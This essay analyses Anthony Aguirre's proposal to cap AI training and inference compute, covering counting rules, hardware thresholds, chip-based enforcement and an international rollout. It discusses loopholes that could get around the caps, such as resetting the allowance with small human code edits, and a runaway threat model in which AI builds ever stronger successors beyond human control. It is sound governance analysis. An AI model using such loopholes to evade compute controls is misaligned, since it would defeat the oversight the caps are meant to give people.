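# Anthony Aguirre's proposal to cap the computation used to train and run AI systems

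## What Aguirre proposes and what the caps are for

A compute cap is a legal limit on how much calculation may go into an AI system, or on how fast the system may calculate while it runs. Anthony Aguirre, a physicist at the University of California, Santa Cruz, proposed both kinds in March 2025. He runs the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit he co-founded that works on large-scale risks from technology. He also helped create the forecasting site Metaculus, according to *We must not build AI to replace humans*, the home page of his essay *Keep the Future Human*. In the essay, Aguirre (2025) argues that governments should stop companies from building AI that could replace people wholesale. He wants developers to build "Tool AI" instead, capable systems that stay under human control. He describes his views as compatible with the Institute's official position, but not as a statement of it.

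### Compute, training and inference

Nearly all prominent AI today runs on neural networks, mathematical structures with billions or trillions of adjustable numbers called weights. During training, a computer runs the network on data, scores the result, and adjusts the weights to improve the score, repeating this a huge number of times. Using the trained network to produce outputs, such as a chatbot's replies, is called inference. Compute is the amount of calculation that training or inference takes. It is measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), each of which is a single addition or multiplication.

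Aguirre puts the training of models such as the GPT series, Claude and Gemini at roughly 10^25 to 10^26 FLOP as of early 2025 (10^25 is a 1 followed by 25 zeros). He calculates that if everyone on Earth did one calculation every five seconds without a break, they would need about a billion years to do that many. This is correct, since eight billion people at that pace would do 1.6 billion operations a second, or about 5 × 10^25 over a billion years.

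FLOP measures the total amount of computation, and FLOP/s (FLOP per second) measures its speed. A cluster of chips running at 10^18 FLOP/s performs 10^25 FLOP in about 116 days, while a cluster ten times slower takes a little over three years. Speed also matters for inference, because faster hardware lets the same trained network work through a problem more quickly than a person could, or do more computation on it in the same time. Aguirre estimates that a model of GPT-4's class needs about 10^15 to 10^16 FLOP/s to match the speed at which humans process text. He therefore wants to cap both the total and the speed. In the essay's *Executive summary*, he says the caps are meant to keep AI from being too powerful and from operating too quickly.

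Aguirre defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI that combines high autonomy, generality and intelligence. A self-driving car is autonomous but narrow. AlphaFold, which predicts protein shapes, performs at expert level but only in that domain. He classes GPT-4 as general but neither autonomous nor expert. "Full" AGI would do essentially all human cognitive work, unaided, at or above the level of top experts. Superintelligence would go well beyond that and outperform whole institutions of experts.

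### The four measures

The plan starts with compute accounting. A standards body, such as the National Institute of Standards and Technology in the US, would write rules for counting compute, and developers would report the figures for every model above 10^25 FLOP or 10^18 FLOP/s. They would start with quarterly good-faith estimates and eventually attach a cryptographic certificate to each output. The caps depend on these figures, and developers would also use them to claim exemptions from stricter liability.

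The second measure caps the computation used to train a system at 10^27 FLOP and the speed at which it runs at 10^20 FLOP/s. Aguirre offers both limits as starting values that governments could adjust.

Third, Aguirre would impose strict liability for AGI, making the developer responsible for harm regardless of fault. In the US, someone harmed by a product or activity often has to show that a company was at fault, but the law already applies strict liability to explosives and wild animals. Liability would also be joint and several, so it would fall on every company responsible, and the companies would have to settle their shares among themselves. Executives and board members would be personally liable for gross negligence or willful misconduct, with criminal penalties in the worst cases. A developer could avoid the strict regime by showing that its system is weak, narrow, passive or reliably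 controllable, or that the system used less compute than a threshold set at no more than a tenth of the caps.

The fourth measure is licensing, with stricter requirements for higher tiers. Much of it depends on the "safety case", a developer's evidence-backed argument that a system's risk stays below an authorized level.

| Tier | What puts a system there | Before training | Before deployment |
|---|---|---|---|
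| 0 | Weak in autonomy, generality and intelligence | Nothing | Nothing |
| 1 | Strong in one of them | Nothing | Possibly a safety case, depending on risk and use |
| 2 | Strong in two | Registration with a national authority | Approved safety case and independent audits |
| 3 | Strong in all three (AGI) | Approval of a safety and security plan | Safety case guaranteeing bounded risk, plus features such as a permanent kill switch |
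| 4 | Above either cap | Forbidden | Forbidden |

Aguirre's definition of the top tier is ambiguous. It covers any model that "also" exceeds a cap, which could mean that the tier includes only AGI that exceeds one. His main text is broader and applies the limit to the compute behind any AI model's output. On that reading, a model that exceeded a cap would be illegal even if it only forecast the weather.

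### Which job belongs to the caps

Aguirre distinguishes AI development that governments must prohibit from development they must manage. His main target for prohibition is a runaway to superintelligence, in which AGI designs better AI, which designs better AI again, faster than people can follow. A prohibition needs a clear definition and practical enforcement, and a numerical cap on computation provides the definition. Powerful general AI short of a runaway involves many gray areas, so he would rather rely on institutions that can use judgment to manage it.

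In *How to not build AGI*, the essay's eighth chapter, Aguirre calls a compute limit "a somewhat blunt tool", because compute is a proxy for capability, which is itself a proxy for risk. He thinks that unless the limit is "quite low", it is unlikely to prevent AGI that could badly disrupt society. He therefore proposes liability and licensing to address AGI. Liability would come first because it could be put in place quickly. AI developers are already liable for damage they cause, so legislators would only have to clarify the rules for the riskiest systems, whereas the EU's AI Act took about three and a half years to go from proposal to entry into force. Aguirre hopes that companies whose leaders could be held personally liable will choose not to build full AGI until they can make it trustworthy and controllable. He would also let judges order a halt to clearly dangerous work.

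Aguirre is less careful about this division elsewhere. In the caption to the chapter's closing diagram, he credits the caps with "avoiding full AGI and effectively prohibiting superintelligence", and he introduces the four measures together as a prohibition on both. But Tier 3 exists for AGI that stays under the caps and offers it a route to approval, so the tier would be empty if the caps kept AGI out. The more defensible reading is that the caps would stop any AGI that needs more compute than they allow and let the rest through to licensing. They are therefore fairly judged by whether they would prevent superintelligence. How much AGI they would stop depends on how much compute AGI takes, and Aguirre accepts that a higher or lower cap might prove right as that becomes clearer.

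### Why ban superintelligence at all

Aguirre would let companies build AGI if they could show it was safe, so he needs a reason for treating superintelligence differently. Stripped down, his argument runs:

1. No person or institution could control a superintelligence.
2. Competition prevents any one company or country from stopping alone.
3. So governments must set a limit together, and each must be able to check that the others are keeping to it.

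Aguirre supports the first premise largely by analogy. One analogy is a chief executive whose entire staff works at a hundred times her speed, and another is a fern in charge of General Motors. Even if the bylaws required the company to do what the fern wants, the two differ so much in speed and range of action that "control" would mean nothing, and someone might rewrite the bylaws. He adds a formal argument from Ashby's law of requisite variety, which he summarizes as the rule that a controller needs as many dials as the thing it controls has degrees of freedom. This argument seems weaker than the fern analogy. A driver can manage a car with a wheel and a few pedals, because the driver cares about only a few of the things a car can do. The harder problem is that a superintelligence, unlike a car, might have aims of its own and be able to get around the controls.

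AI companies' answer is to have each generation of AI help align the next (that is, make it reliably do what people want). Aguirre replies by returning to his fern analogy. The fern charms a first grader into looking after it, the first grader leaves instructions for a second grader, and so on up to the head of General Motors. Each handover may feel like a success, but the company still ends up doing roughly what its executives and shareholders want. The analogy shows how such a chain could fail, but not that every chain must, because that depends on how much is lost at each step, which an analogy can't measure.

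Aguirre writes that the impossibility of control "approaches a mathematical fact", then concedes in a note that the formal results are less thorough than those of pure mathematics. He also hopes that some very different kind of AI could be provably safe. These concessions do little to weaken his argument, because his ban would last only until an international agreement lifted it. He therefore needs the first premise to hold for AI as companies build it now, not for every possible AI.

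For the second premise, he lists the ways a race to AGI can end. The racers agree or are forced to stop; one of them wins and stops the others; they destroy each other's capacity to race; or several reach superintelligence at about the same time. To win, a racer must get there first and keep its rivals from following, and those rivals include nuclear-armed states that would see the attempt as a threat to their existence. If several get there together, AI developers will have rushed past the work needed to control superintelligence. The remaining option is to stop, but no racer will stop while it expects the others to continue.

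Taken too far, this premise would also undermine the conclusion, because governments compete too. Aguirre's answer is that the US and China must each first decide, for their own reasons, that they don't want superintelligence. There are rough precedents for this. Militaries could probably have created genetically engineered soldiers and chose not to. Late in the Cold War, Washington and Moscow came to see that neither could win a nuclear war, and arms reductions followed. But he admits that the record of *preventing* a major power from developing a technology it badly wants "isn't great". A cap can only help build trust between governments that already want to stop, so its success depends heavily on whether they come to believe the first premise.

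Aguirre chose to cap compute because he wants a limit that others can check. Nobody can reliably inspect software and certify that it falls short of superintelligence, but compute can be counted, and it depends on specialized chips that only a few companies make. Aguirre would also endorse *A Narrow Path*, a rival plan to channel all frontier AI development through a single international body, but he expects it to require even more political will than his own.

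### Caps and reporting thresholds

Several laws already set reporting thresholds for compute. A system above one of these thresholds is still legal, though its developer takes on duties, whereas a system above a cap is illegal.

The EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model has "high impact capabilities" if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP, and classes it as a model with systemic risk, according to the European Commission's *Article 51*, consolidated to July 2026. This classification brings extra obligations but does not ban the model. The Commission can also classify a model this way based on other evidence of its capabilities or impact, and can change the threshold as algorithms and hardware improve. Aguirre expects the Act to reduce some risks, but faults it for doing nothing to prevent the development of AGI or superintelligence.

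California's threshold is ten times higher. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) defines a "frontier model" as one trained with more than 10^26 operations, including any later fine-tuning. Its developer must publish a transparency report when it releases the model and report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risks. The bill sets no upper limit on the size of a model. According to the California Department of Technology's *Transparency in Frontier AI Act* page, the department must advise by January 1, 2027, and every year after that, on whether to update the definition. It must consider whether developers can tell in advance that the law will cover them and whether outsiders can verify it, which is close to what Aguirre wants from a cap.

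The 2023 US executive order on AI set reporting thresholds for both total training computation and computing speed. The order, published in the Federal Register (2023), required companies to report their training plans, security measures and safety test results for models trained with more than 10^26 operations, or 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequence data. Owners of computing clusters capable of 10^20 operations per second had to report each cluster's location and capacity. Aguirre's inference cap is also 10^20 operations per second, but it would prohibit running an AI system any faster, while the order's threshold applied to the hardware in a single data center and triggered a report. President Trump revoked the order on January 20, 2025 (White House, *Initial Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions*, 2025), about six weeks before Aguirre published his essay.

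Aguirre's plan would require developers to report at 10^25 FLOP or 10^18 FLOP/s, and would ban anything above caps of 10^27 FLOP or 10^20 FLOP/s. The reporting thresholds can be much less accurate than the caps, because a threshold set too low only makes some developers report unnecessarily. A cap set too low outlaws useful systems, and one set too high allows the systems it was meant to prevent.

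## What the two caps count and where they are set

Whether a system exceeds a cap depends on which calculations count toward it. A developer could count only the final training run, or it could also include the compute used for data preparation, failed experiments, and any other AI models the system learned from. These choices can change the total severalfold, so Aguirre proposes counting rules in the appendixes to *Keep the Future Human*.

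### The counting rules

Aguirre starts with one output of an AI model, such as a paragraph of text, and counts every digital computation that could have changed that output if its result had been different. He calls this set the compute causal graph. It includes the calculations the model performs to produce the output, as well as those behind its input, its training data and its training. If any of that material came from another AI model, the calculations behind that model count too, and so on backwards. The chain stops where a person has significantly changed the material. An earlier computation that could physically have affected the output counts unless there is a clear reason to think it made no difference.

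Aguirre uses the graph to define three quantities:

- Training Compute is the total compute in the causal graph of a neural network, including data preparation, training, fine-tuning and anything else that went into it.
- Output Compute is the total compute in the causal graph of a single output. It includes the Training Compute of every network involved.
- Inference Compute Rate is how fast Output Compute changes over a series of outputs. Aguirre also describes it as the compute used to produce the next output, divided by the time between outputs.

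For a single network trained on data that people made, Training Compute is the figure developers usually report. For a fine-tuned model, which is a finished model that has been trained further, the total includes the original model's compute, the compute used to prepare the new data, and the compute used for the further training. In distillation, a student model trains on the outputs of a teacher model, which is usually stronger, and the student's total includes the compute used to train both.

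If a developer trains a teacher with 9 × 10^26 FLOP and then a student with 2 × 10^26, each run is below the cap of 10^27. But the student's Training Compute includes the teacher's, which brings it to 1.1 × 10^27, so only the teacher is legal. This rule stops developers from getting around the cap by splitting a large training run in two. The teacher's full 9 × 10^26 FLOP counts toward the student's total whether the student learned from a thousand of the teacher's answers or a billion.

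Aguirre is much more lenient about discarded trials. If a developer trains several models and people decide which ones to throw away, the computation used to train the rejected models doesn't count. A company could do twenty runs of 5 × 10^26 FLOP each, have its researchers keep the best model, and report 5 × 10^26 FLOP after using 10^28. If a program chose the model instead, all twenty runs would presumably count. Strictly speaking, the rejected runs belong in the causal graph either way, because their results affected which model was kept. The exemption fits Aguirre's general idea that a human decision breaks the causal chain, but it leaves the total computation a company uses for experiments uncapped.

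Even so, his rules are stricter than the guidelines for measuring compute published by the Frontier Model Forum, a body set up by leading AI companies. Aguirre considers the Forum's guidelines less precise and says they leave out more compute. If lawmakers used the Forum's method, a cap of 10^27 FLOP would therefore permit larger systems than he intends.

### Training Compute or Output Compute

Aguirre is inconsistent about which quantity the 10^27 FLOP cap applies to. In chapter 8 of the essay, he limits the total compute that goes into any AI model's output (Output Compute). In Appendix B, which sketches how governments could introduce the caps, he asks companies to stop training runs whose Training Compute might exceed the limit. Appendix D, which contains the licensing tiers, also refers to training.

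A cap on Training Compute and a cap on Output Compute would often have the same effect, because training a large model takes far more compute than writing one reply. They differ for systems built from several models. If two models, each trained independently with 6 × 10^26 FLOP, work on a problem together, neither breaks the cap on Training Compute. But the Output Compute of their joint work includes the training of both models, so it is at least 1.2 × 10^27 FLOP, which breaks the cap on Output Compute.

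They also differ for long tasks. A model trained with 9.9 × 10^26 FLOP has 10^25 FLOP left before its output reaches the cap. At the maximum legal speed, it would use that up in about 28 hours, and a task in which each step builds on the last would then have to stop. A new, unrelated task could start again from 9.9 × 10^26 FLOP.

Lawmakers would have to choose between capping Output Compute and Training Compute. Capping Output Compute would better address Aguirre's worries, since he expects much of AI's future capability to come from combining models and letting them work for longer. Capping Training Compute would be simpler to apply, because a developer can estimate the total before training starts.

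### The levels and what they mean in hardware

The two caps are the highest of three levels in the plan. The table gives the number of Nvidia H100 chips needed to reach each speed, assuming an H100 performs about 10^15 operations per second.

| What happens | Total compute | Speed | H100 chips at that speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| The developer must report | Above 10^25 FLOP, or | Above 10^18 FLOP/s | 1,000 |
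| The developer can claim exemption from strict liability | Below a threshold of at most 10^26 FLOP, and | Below a threshold of at most 10^19 FLOP/s | 10,000 |
| The system is illegal | Above 10^27 FLOP, or | Above 10^20 FLOP/s | 100,000 |

A cluster running at the inference cap would take about 116 days to reach the training cap, the same as at the reporting level. The chip counts assume full rated speed, which real workloads rarely reach, so in practice a cluster of somewhat more than 100,000 H100s could stay under the inference cap.

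At least one data center was already faster than this by late 2025. *Today's largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs* (Lee, 2025), published by the research group Epoch AI, calculated that Microsoft's Fairwater Atlanta site could do 23 training runs of GPT-4's size every month. Aguirre puts GPT-4 at about 2 × 10^25 FLOP, which implies that the site could sustain about 1.8 × 10^20 FLOP/s and reach the training cap in a little over two months. Lee expected the Colossus 2 data center to have more than twice that capacity by the end of 2026, and Microsoft's Fairwater Wisconsin site to manage over 225 such runs a month by the end of 2027. At the Wisconsin site's rate, a single run could reach the cap in under a week.

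The caps would not make data centers illegal, because they apply to AI systems and a data center can run many at once. It is less clear whether a single training run could legally use a whole data center. Aguirre applies the speed limit to inference, but he also says that training amounts to many inferences in succession, with adjustments to the weights in between. The distinction is even less clear in reinforcement learning, where the model produces huge numbers of answers and the developer's software scores them and adjusts the model accordingly. If those answers count as outputs, the speed limit applies to training as well.

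The count also depends on how precise each operation is. Chips can represent numbers with 16 bits, or less precisely with 8 or 4, and they work faster with fewer bits. Aguirre notes that the performance of AI hardware can vary by a factor of ten or more with precision and chip architecture. He proposes standardizing on 16-bit operations and establishing conversion factors for the rest.

The number of chips the caps allow depends on the numerical precision at which operations are counted. Aguirre equates the reporting threshold of 10^18 FLOP/s with about 1,000 H100s or about 100 of Nvidia's newer B200s, which makes the B200 ten times as fast. At 16-bit precision it is only a little over twice as fast, and the factor of ten appears only if one counts the B200's 4-bit operations. The inference cap allows about 10,000 B200s if counted at 4-bit precision, or about 45,000 at 16-bit.

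A conversion factor could also affect which precision developers choose. If an 8-bit operation counts as half a 16-bit one, a developer that can train well at 8 bits gets twice as many operations under the cap. Counting it as a full operation would remove that advantage and give developers less reason to use 8-bit arithmetic.

### How the numbers changed

Aguirre has raised both caps since he first proposed them. In the November 2023 version of his essay, he used the letters N and M instead of exact numbers, but set the caps at roughly the level of AI at the time, about 10^25 FLOP for training and 10^15 to 10^16 FLOP/s for inference. In September 2024 he used 10^26 FLOP and 10^16 FLOP/s. In March 2025 he raised the training cap tenfold and the inference cap ten-thousandfold.

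Aguirre briefly explains that he set the training cap at 10^27 FLOP because this was more than anyone had yet used to train an AI system. The earlier figure of 10^26 was at the top of his own estimate for existing models, so it might have outlawed some of them. He doesn't derive 10^27 from an estimate of what superintelligence would require.

Aguirre gives no reason for the much larger change to the inference cap, but the old limit had two obvious problems. The first was that it was low, equivalent to about ten H100s. The second was that consumer graphics cards might reach it. In 2024 Aguirre calculated that a top consumer card, the RTX 4090, ran at a thirtieth of the limit, and that such cards might reach it in a decade or so. The new cap is equivalent to about 300,000 RTX 4090s.

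The other problem was the arrival of reasoning models, such as OpenAI's o3, announced in December 2024, which generate a long chain of intermediate steps before they answer. Aguirre estimates that o3 spent 10^21 to 10^22 FLOP on each puzzle in ARC-AGI, a test of abstract reasoning. A competent person needs perhaps 10 to 100 seconds per puzzle, so o3 would have to run at around 10^20 FLOP/s to match that speed. The new cap is also 10^20 FLOP/s, and he may have derived it from this calculation. Under the old limit, o3 would have needed 28 hours to 12 days per puzzle.

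If this is the origin of the cap, it limits how fast a computation-heavy reasoning model can run. It is much looser for a model that needs less computation. Aguirre estimates that the original GPT-4 would run at human speed if it produced about seven tokens (words or parts of words) per second, with each token taking 560 trillion operations. That comes to about 4 × 10^15 FLOP/s, and the cap would allow roughly 25,000 times as much.

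Elsewhere in the essay, he describes a "bare baseline" for superintelligence: many AGIs, each much more capable than the best human expert, working together at 100 times human speed. GPT-4 was nowhere near that capable, but if an AGI needed only as much computation to run as GPT-4 did, 250 copies could work at that speed without exceeding the inference cap of 10^20 FLOP/s. The cap therefore rules out his example only if AGI turns out to need far more computation per thought than GPT-4 did.

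In both September 2024 and March 2025, Aguirre wrote that hard limits could hold AI's general capability "to approximately human level". The old inference cap was close to his estimate of human speed for the models of the time. The new one seems less likely to achieve the same result without liability and licensing.

### Hard cases

Aguirre says that for a network running at a steady rate, the Inference Compute Rate is approximately the speed of the whole cluster. By that measure, if a company serves millions of separate chats from one cluster, they all count together toward the cap. A chatbot as demanding as the original GPT-4 would reach the cap with about 25,000 simultaneous conversations at human pace. Aguirre notes that later models of similar quality need as little as 3 × 10^14 FLOP/s per conversation, which would raise the number to about 330,000, but that is still few for a popular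 product.

The causal graph gives a different answer. One customer's recipe has no effect on another customer's tax question, so the two chats belong to separate series of outputs, and each uses only a tiny fraction of the permitted speed. This seems the better reading, since thousands of unrelated chats don't add up to one AI thinking faster. Counting the whole cluster would also be easy to get around, because the company could spread its customers over several smaller clusters without changing any conversation. But on this reading an inspector could no longer rely on the cluster's total speed and would have to know which outputs feed into which. Chips usually process many customers' requests together, so under Aguirre's rule for doubtful cases the company might have to show that the chats are independent.

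The cap ought to cover teams of cooperating agents. If 10,000 agents each run at 10^17 FLOP/s on the same research project, each is a thousand times below the inference cap, but the team is ten times above it. If the agents read one another's results, each agent's later work depends on the whole team's earlier work, so their calculations belong to one causal graph. Aguirre seems to have tightened the rule with this in mind. In September 2024 he proposed a speed limit for "a given neural network", but warned that enough well-made networks, correctly connected, might amount to superhuman AI. By March 2025 he was applying the limit to whole systems of connected networks and other software.

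The timing is harder because Aguirre doesn't specify an averaging period. Suppose the agents exchange results once an hour. Between exchanges, each agent's Output Compute grows at a legal 10^17 FLOP/s. When an agent reads the others' results, its Output Compute jumps by an hour of the whole team's work, or 3.6 × 10^24 FLOP, perhaps within a second. Averaged over the hour, the team runs at 10^21 FLOP/s, but over most individual minutes it appears to comply. Aguirre also doesn't define an "output", which could be a token, a message or a finished report. A technical standard would have to set the averaging period and define an output.

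The causal graph becomes very large when earlier models write the code that trains a new one. Changing that code could change the new model's outputs, so the earlier models' Training Compute counts toward the new model's total unless a person significantly changed the code. Suppose each model in a series takes 3 × 10^26 FLOP to train and writes the training code for the next without human help. The fourth model's total would be 1.2 × 10^27 FLOP, and the model would be illegal.

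This may be the most useful feature of Aguirre's definition, because the runaway he fears is such a series. Every generation would draw on the same allowance of 10^27 FLOP, however efficient the individual training runs became. But the allowance resets whenever a person makes a "significant" change, and Aguirre doesn't say how much change that requires. A developer would have a strong reason to let an engineer rewrite a few functions in each generation and claim a new allowance.

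AI-written training data has the opposite problem, because the rule could catch models that nobody means to ban. Ordinary web pages include text by many chatbots, some of it posted without human editing. Taken literally, the definition adds the full Training Compute of each chatbot to the total for any model trained on those pages. Ten unrelated chatbots at 10^26 FLOP each would use up the cap, even if their text made up a tiny share of the data. Regulators would need to ignore small contributions or count them in proportion, and either change would again allow some of the evasion that the strict distillation rule prevents.

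### Why FLOP/s is a poor measure of inference speed

Even if the count is exact, two clusters with the same number of FLOP/s can run the same model at very different speeds. To produce each token, the chips must fetch the model's weights from memory, do the arithmetic and exchange results with one another, and any of these steps can delay the rest. *Efficient LLM Inference* (2025) therefore models a system's speed from its compute, memory bandwidth (how fast it can read from memory), memory capacity, and the delays when chips synchronize.

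An H100 can read roughly 3 × 10^12 bytes per second from memory. At 16-bit precision, each weight takes up two bytes and needs about two operations per token. A chip serving one user can therefore do only about 3 × 10^12 operations per second, or around 0.3% of its rated speed, and spends nearly all its time waiting for data from memory. Serving many users at once raises this rate, because the chip can read each weight once and use it for all of them.

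Epoch AI introduced an Inference Performance Index in November 2026 to deal with this problem. Li (2026), in *Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance*, compares chips by their memory and communication between chips as well as their FLOP/s. Li reports in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* that capacity for running AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while 8-bit computing capacity grew 2.6-fold. On average, each unit of rated compute could thus do about 1.8 times as much agent work as a year before.

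This is a bigger problem for Aguirre's shortcut of using the cluster's total speed than for his definition, which covers only the compute actually used. If faster memory lets the same chips run a model twice as quickly, they perform twice as many operations per second, and the Inference Compute Rate doubles. A regulator who metered those operations would detect the increase, but one who multiplied the number of chips by their rated speed would not.

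## Why compute was chosen and whether the caps could be enforced

A regulator can meter the operations a chip performs only if it has some control over the chip. Aguirre thinks governments can get that control, which is mainly why he would limit compute instead of something closer to the danger, such as what a model can do. Unlike AI hardware, software costs almost nothing to copy, crosses borders easily, and can be changed instantly by its users.

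His case for compute has three premises:

1. The most capable AI takes huge amounts of compute, both to train and to run.
2. With good counting rules, inspectors can measure and audit compute with little ambiguity.
3. The hardware is scarce and expensive, and only a few firms can make it.

The first premise may weaken as developers learn to do more with less compute, and the second depends on a technical standard that nobody has written yet. Whether anyone could enforce a cap depends on the third.

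### How scarce the hardware is

Aguirre compares large amounts of compute to enriched uranium. One Dutch firm, ASML, makes the machines that etch advanced AI chips. The Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC made over 90 percent of the world's advanced semiconductors as of 2023, according to CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership*, and Nvidia, AMD, Google and a few others design most AI hardware. Aguirre concludes that checking compliance would require cooperation from only "a handful of large companies". A rule for these chips would also not affect most chip buyers. High-end AI chips for data centers were fewer than one in 400,000 of all chips produced in 2023, according to a figure cited in *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025).

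The obvious objection is that China makes its own AI chips. *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026) estimates that Huawei's data center in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, which runs on the company's Ascend chips, has the computing capacity of about 81,000 Nvidia H100s, roughly 7% of the capacity of Colossus 2, the world's largest AI data center. *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?* (Somala and Bye, 2026) projects that Huawei will produce about 1/25 as much compute as Nvidia in 2026 and stay around four years behind until 2030, mainly because US export controls keep the best chipmaking machines out of China.

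But a cap is an absolute number, so a data center with far less computing power than Colossus 2 can still exceed it. At full rated speed, 81,000 H100s perform about 8 × 10^19 operations per second, just under the inference cap. At that speed, Horinger would reach the training cap in a little under five months, or in about a year at a more realistic 40% of rated speed. Somala and Bye estimate Huawei's 2026 output at 1.5 million chips and rate its newest chip as equivalent to half an H100. On those figures, one year's production could supply about seven clusters, each with a speed equal to the inference cap.

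So the handful of companies has to include Huawei and its manufacturer, SMIC, and the US government can't give orders to either. The supply chain therefore helps with enforcement less than Aguirre suggests. The US could use it to enforce a cap on American companies and on anyone who depends on chips from the US and its allies, but a cap in China would work only with the Chinese government's consent. Aguirre's plan does provide for this, because it requires China to sign an agreement and impose the rules on its own chipmakers.

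Using the advantage too aggressively could also reduce it. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, warned in *Secure, Governable Chips* (2024) that far-reaching export controls risk driving American firms out of chip supply chains. Chips that stop working without a foreign company's permission could have the same effect, since some buyers would presumably accept a slower chip to avoid that condition.

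### How a chip could enforce a limit

Unlike uranium, a chip can be designed to help enforce the rules on its own use. Most modern phones install only approved operating systems, and their owners can lock them remotely after a theft. Intel and IBM already sell processors with capabilities that customers pay to unlock later. Aguirre wants similar features on AI chips, controlled by a "governor". A chip would need the governor's signed permission to keep computing.

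The enforcement scheme relies on a private key, a secret number stored in each chip that nobody can read out, including the chip's owner. The chip uses the key to sign messages. Anyone with the matching public key can check that a message was signed by that chip and hasn't been altered since.

Signed messages can show roughly where a chip is. A station sends the chip a message and times the signed reply. If the reply takes 10 milliseconds, the chip is at most 1,500 kilometers away, because light travels 3,000 kilometers in that time and the signal has to go both ways. Several stations can narrow down the location. An owner can delay the reply to make the chip seem farther away, but can't make it seem nearer unless another machine has the chip's key.

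The governor can also control which chips work together. Chips that train a large model have to exchange results constantly over very fast links. If each chip can link only to chips on an approved list, the list limits the size of the cluster. A list of 10,000 H100s would limit a cluster to 10^19 FLOP/s, and a run at that speed would take more than three years to reach the training cap.

Metering limits the total computation directly. The governor licenses a chip or cluster for a certain amount of computation, and when the allowance runs out, the chip sends the governor a request containing a new random number. The governor signs a reply that includes the number and a new allowance, and the chip checks the signature and resumes work. The random number stops the owner from reusing an old reply. If each license covered 10^24 FLOP, a cluster of 100,000 H100s would use one up in just under three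 hours, and a training run would reach the cap after using a thousand. The governor would stop the run by not sending another. It could also enforce a speed limit by spacing out the licenses, though Aguirre suggests enforcing that limit through the connection lists or "by more sophisticated means".

A meter counts a chip's operations but doesn't show which model they were for. If a developer distills one model into another, the counting rules include the first model's compute, but the meter on the second run won't show it. To address this, Aguirre proposes attested training, in which the hardware produces cryptographic proof of the code, data and compute behind a model. The proof identifies the data, but somebody still has to establish where it came from.

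### What today's chips can do

Aguirre says the relevant chips already have the hardware for "a first version" of this system. In Appendix B of *Keep the Future Human*, he adds that software and firmware updates could meet many of the requirements on existing chips, but that robust, long-term solutions would need changes to later generations of chips.

CNAS broadly agrees, having found that leading chips, including those of AMD and Nvidia, already had many of the necessary features. Google, for example, uses such features to verify remotely that nobody has compromised the chips in its data centers. But manufacturers don't usually design these features to withstand a well-resourced attacker with physical access to the chip, which a data center's owner has. CNAS estimated that leading firms would need between 18 months and four years to develop what is missing.

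More recent work supports the same division. rebuilding.tech's *Conditional Export Controls on AI Chips* says that location checks based on signal delay could use functions already on advanced chips, while other mechanisms may need years of research. Ansari's *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) reports a finding by the research organization RAND that H100s already have counters for FLOP, memory use and traffic between chips. Ansari considers adapting these counters the cheapest way to meter compute but the weakest against cheating, because they were designed for debugging and are accessible to firmware.

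Ansari rated 20 hardware mechanisms for readiness and found that those an international treaty would need most, including metering on the chip and cryptographic proof of training, were the least mature. He cites an estimate that, once developed, they would take another four years to reach enough of the world's chips. Development and rollout together would take five and a half to eight years. If chipmakers had started when Aguirre published his essay, they would have finished between late 2030 and early 2033. Ansari worries that chip manufacturing may not stay concentrated for that long.

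| Task | What current chips offer | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Show where a chip is | Signed replies that a station can time | Stronger protection for the chip's key |
| Limit cluster size | Counters for traffic between chips | Secure links that work only between approved chips |
| Count operations | Performance counters | Counters that an owner can't tamper with |
| Stop a chip that lacks permission | Security hardware that new firmware could use | Resistance to physical attack |
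| Prove how a model was trained | Secure areas of a chip that can vouch for a computation | A mature method for large training runs |

Researchers have designed hardware to fill some of these gaps. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (2025) proposes putting thousands of small security blocks in each chip, each checking for permission separately, so that an attacker has no single part to defeat. Ansari reports that a block would take fewer than 40,000 transistors. Ten thousand blocks would use about 0.5% of the 80 billion transistors on an H100, so space on the chip isn't the obstacle. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees Part III*, discuss a different design, in which a second processor beside the AI chip produces verifiable claims about what the chip has done and will do. All of the chip's traffic would pass through this processor, and Ansari says nobody has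 published an estimate of how much that would slow the chip down.

Neither design has to be unbreakable. Ansari argues for chips that show evidence of tampering, by analogy with the seals and checks of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which verifies that countries don't divert nuclear material to weapons. This evidence is useful only if someone inspects the chips. CNAS also accepts tamper-evident chips where occasional physical inspections are possible, but its design would also need a way to track who owns each chip. Enforcement with such chips would require inspectors inside data centers as well as the cooperation of a few manufacturers, which asks more of the US and China than Aguirre's account implies.

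### The four stages

Appendix B of *Keep the Future Human* gives an example of how governments could introduce the caps. First, the US executive branch cites national security and asks companies to pause any new training run that might exceed the cap. The request goes to every company that is based in the US, does business there, or uses chips manufactured there. TSMC makes most advanced AI chips in Taiwan, so the last condition would exclude them if read literally. Aguirre presumably means chips that American firms design.

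The US also urges other countries to pause, and tells them that it may lift its own pause if they refuse. This protects the US from being the only country to stop, and gives the others a reason to negotiate. But the threat fits badly with Aguirre's argument that nobody can control a superintelligence. If he is right, the US would be threatening to build something as disastrous for itself as for its rivals, so the threat makes sense mainly against governments that don't yet believe him.

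In the second stage, the US makes the rules binding within about a year, through an executive order or an existing agency. Companies register every training run above 10^25 FLOP. Chipmakers build in the controls, and any tightly connected cluster capable of 10^18 FLOP/s, or about 1,000 H100s, needs regular permission from a governor. CNAS and Ansari allow much more than a year for secure hardware, so this stage would have to rely on firmware updates, companies' own reports and ordinary legal penalties. These measures may be enough for large American companies with a lot to lose.

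By default, the governor is the company that sells the chips, so Nvidia would have to cut off its best customers if they exceeded the caps. Google designs its own AI chips and trains its models on them, so it would be its own governor unless regulators appointed someone else.

The third stage is an international agreement between the US, China and any other country that can manufacture advanced chips. The agreement creates an agency modeled on the IAEA to oversee AI training and use. Each member imposes rules on its chipmakers at least as strict as the American ones, and governors report compute figures to the agency as well as to their own governments. Members can get technical help, and they restrict exports of high-end hardware to countries that don't join.

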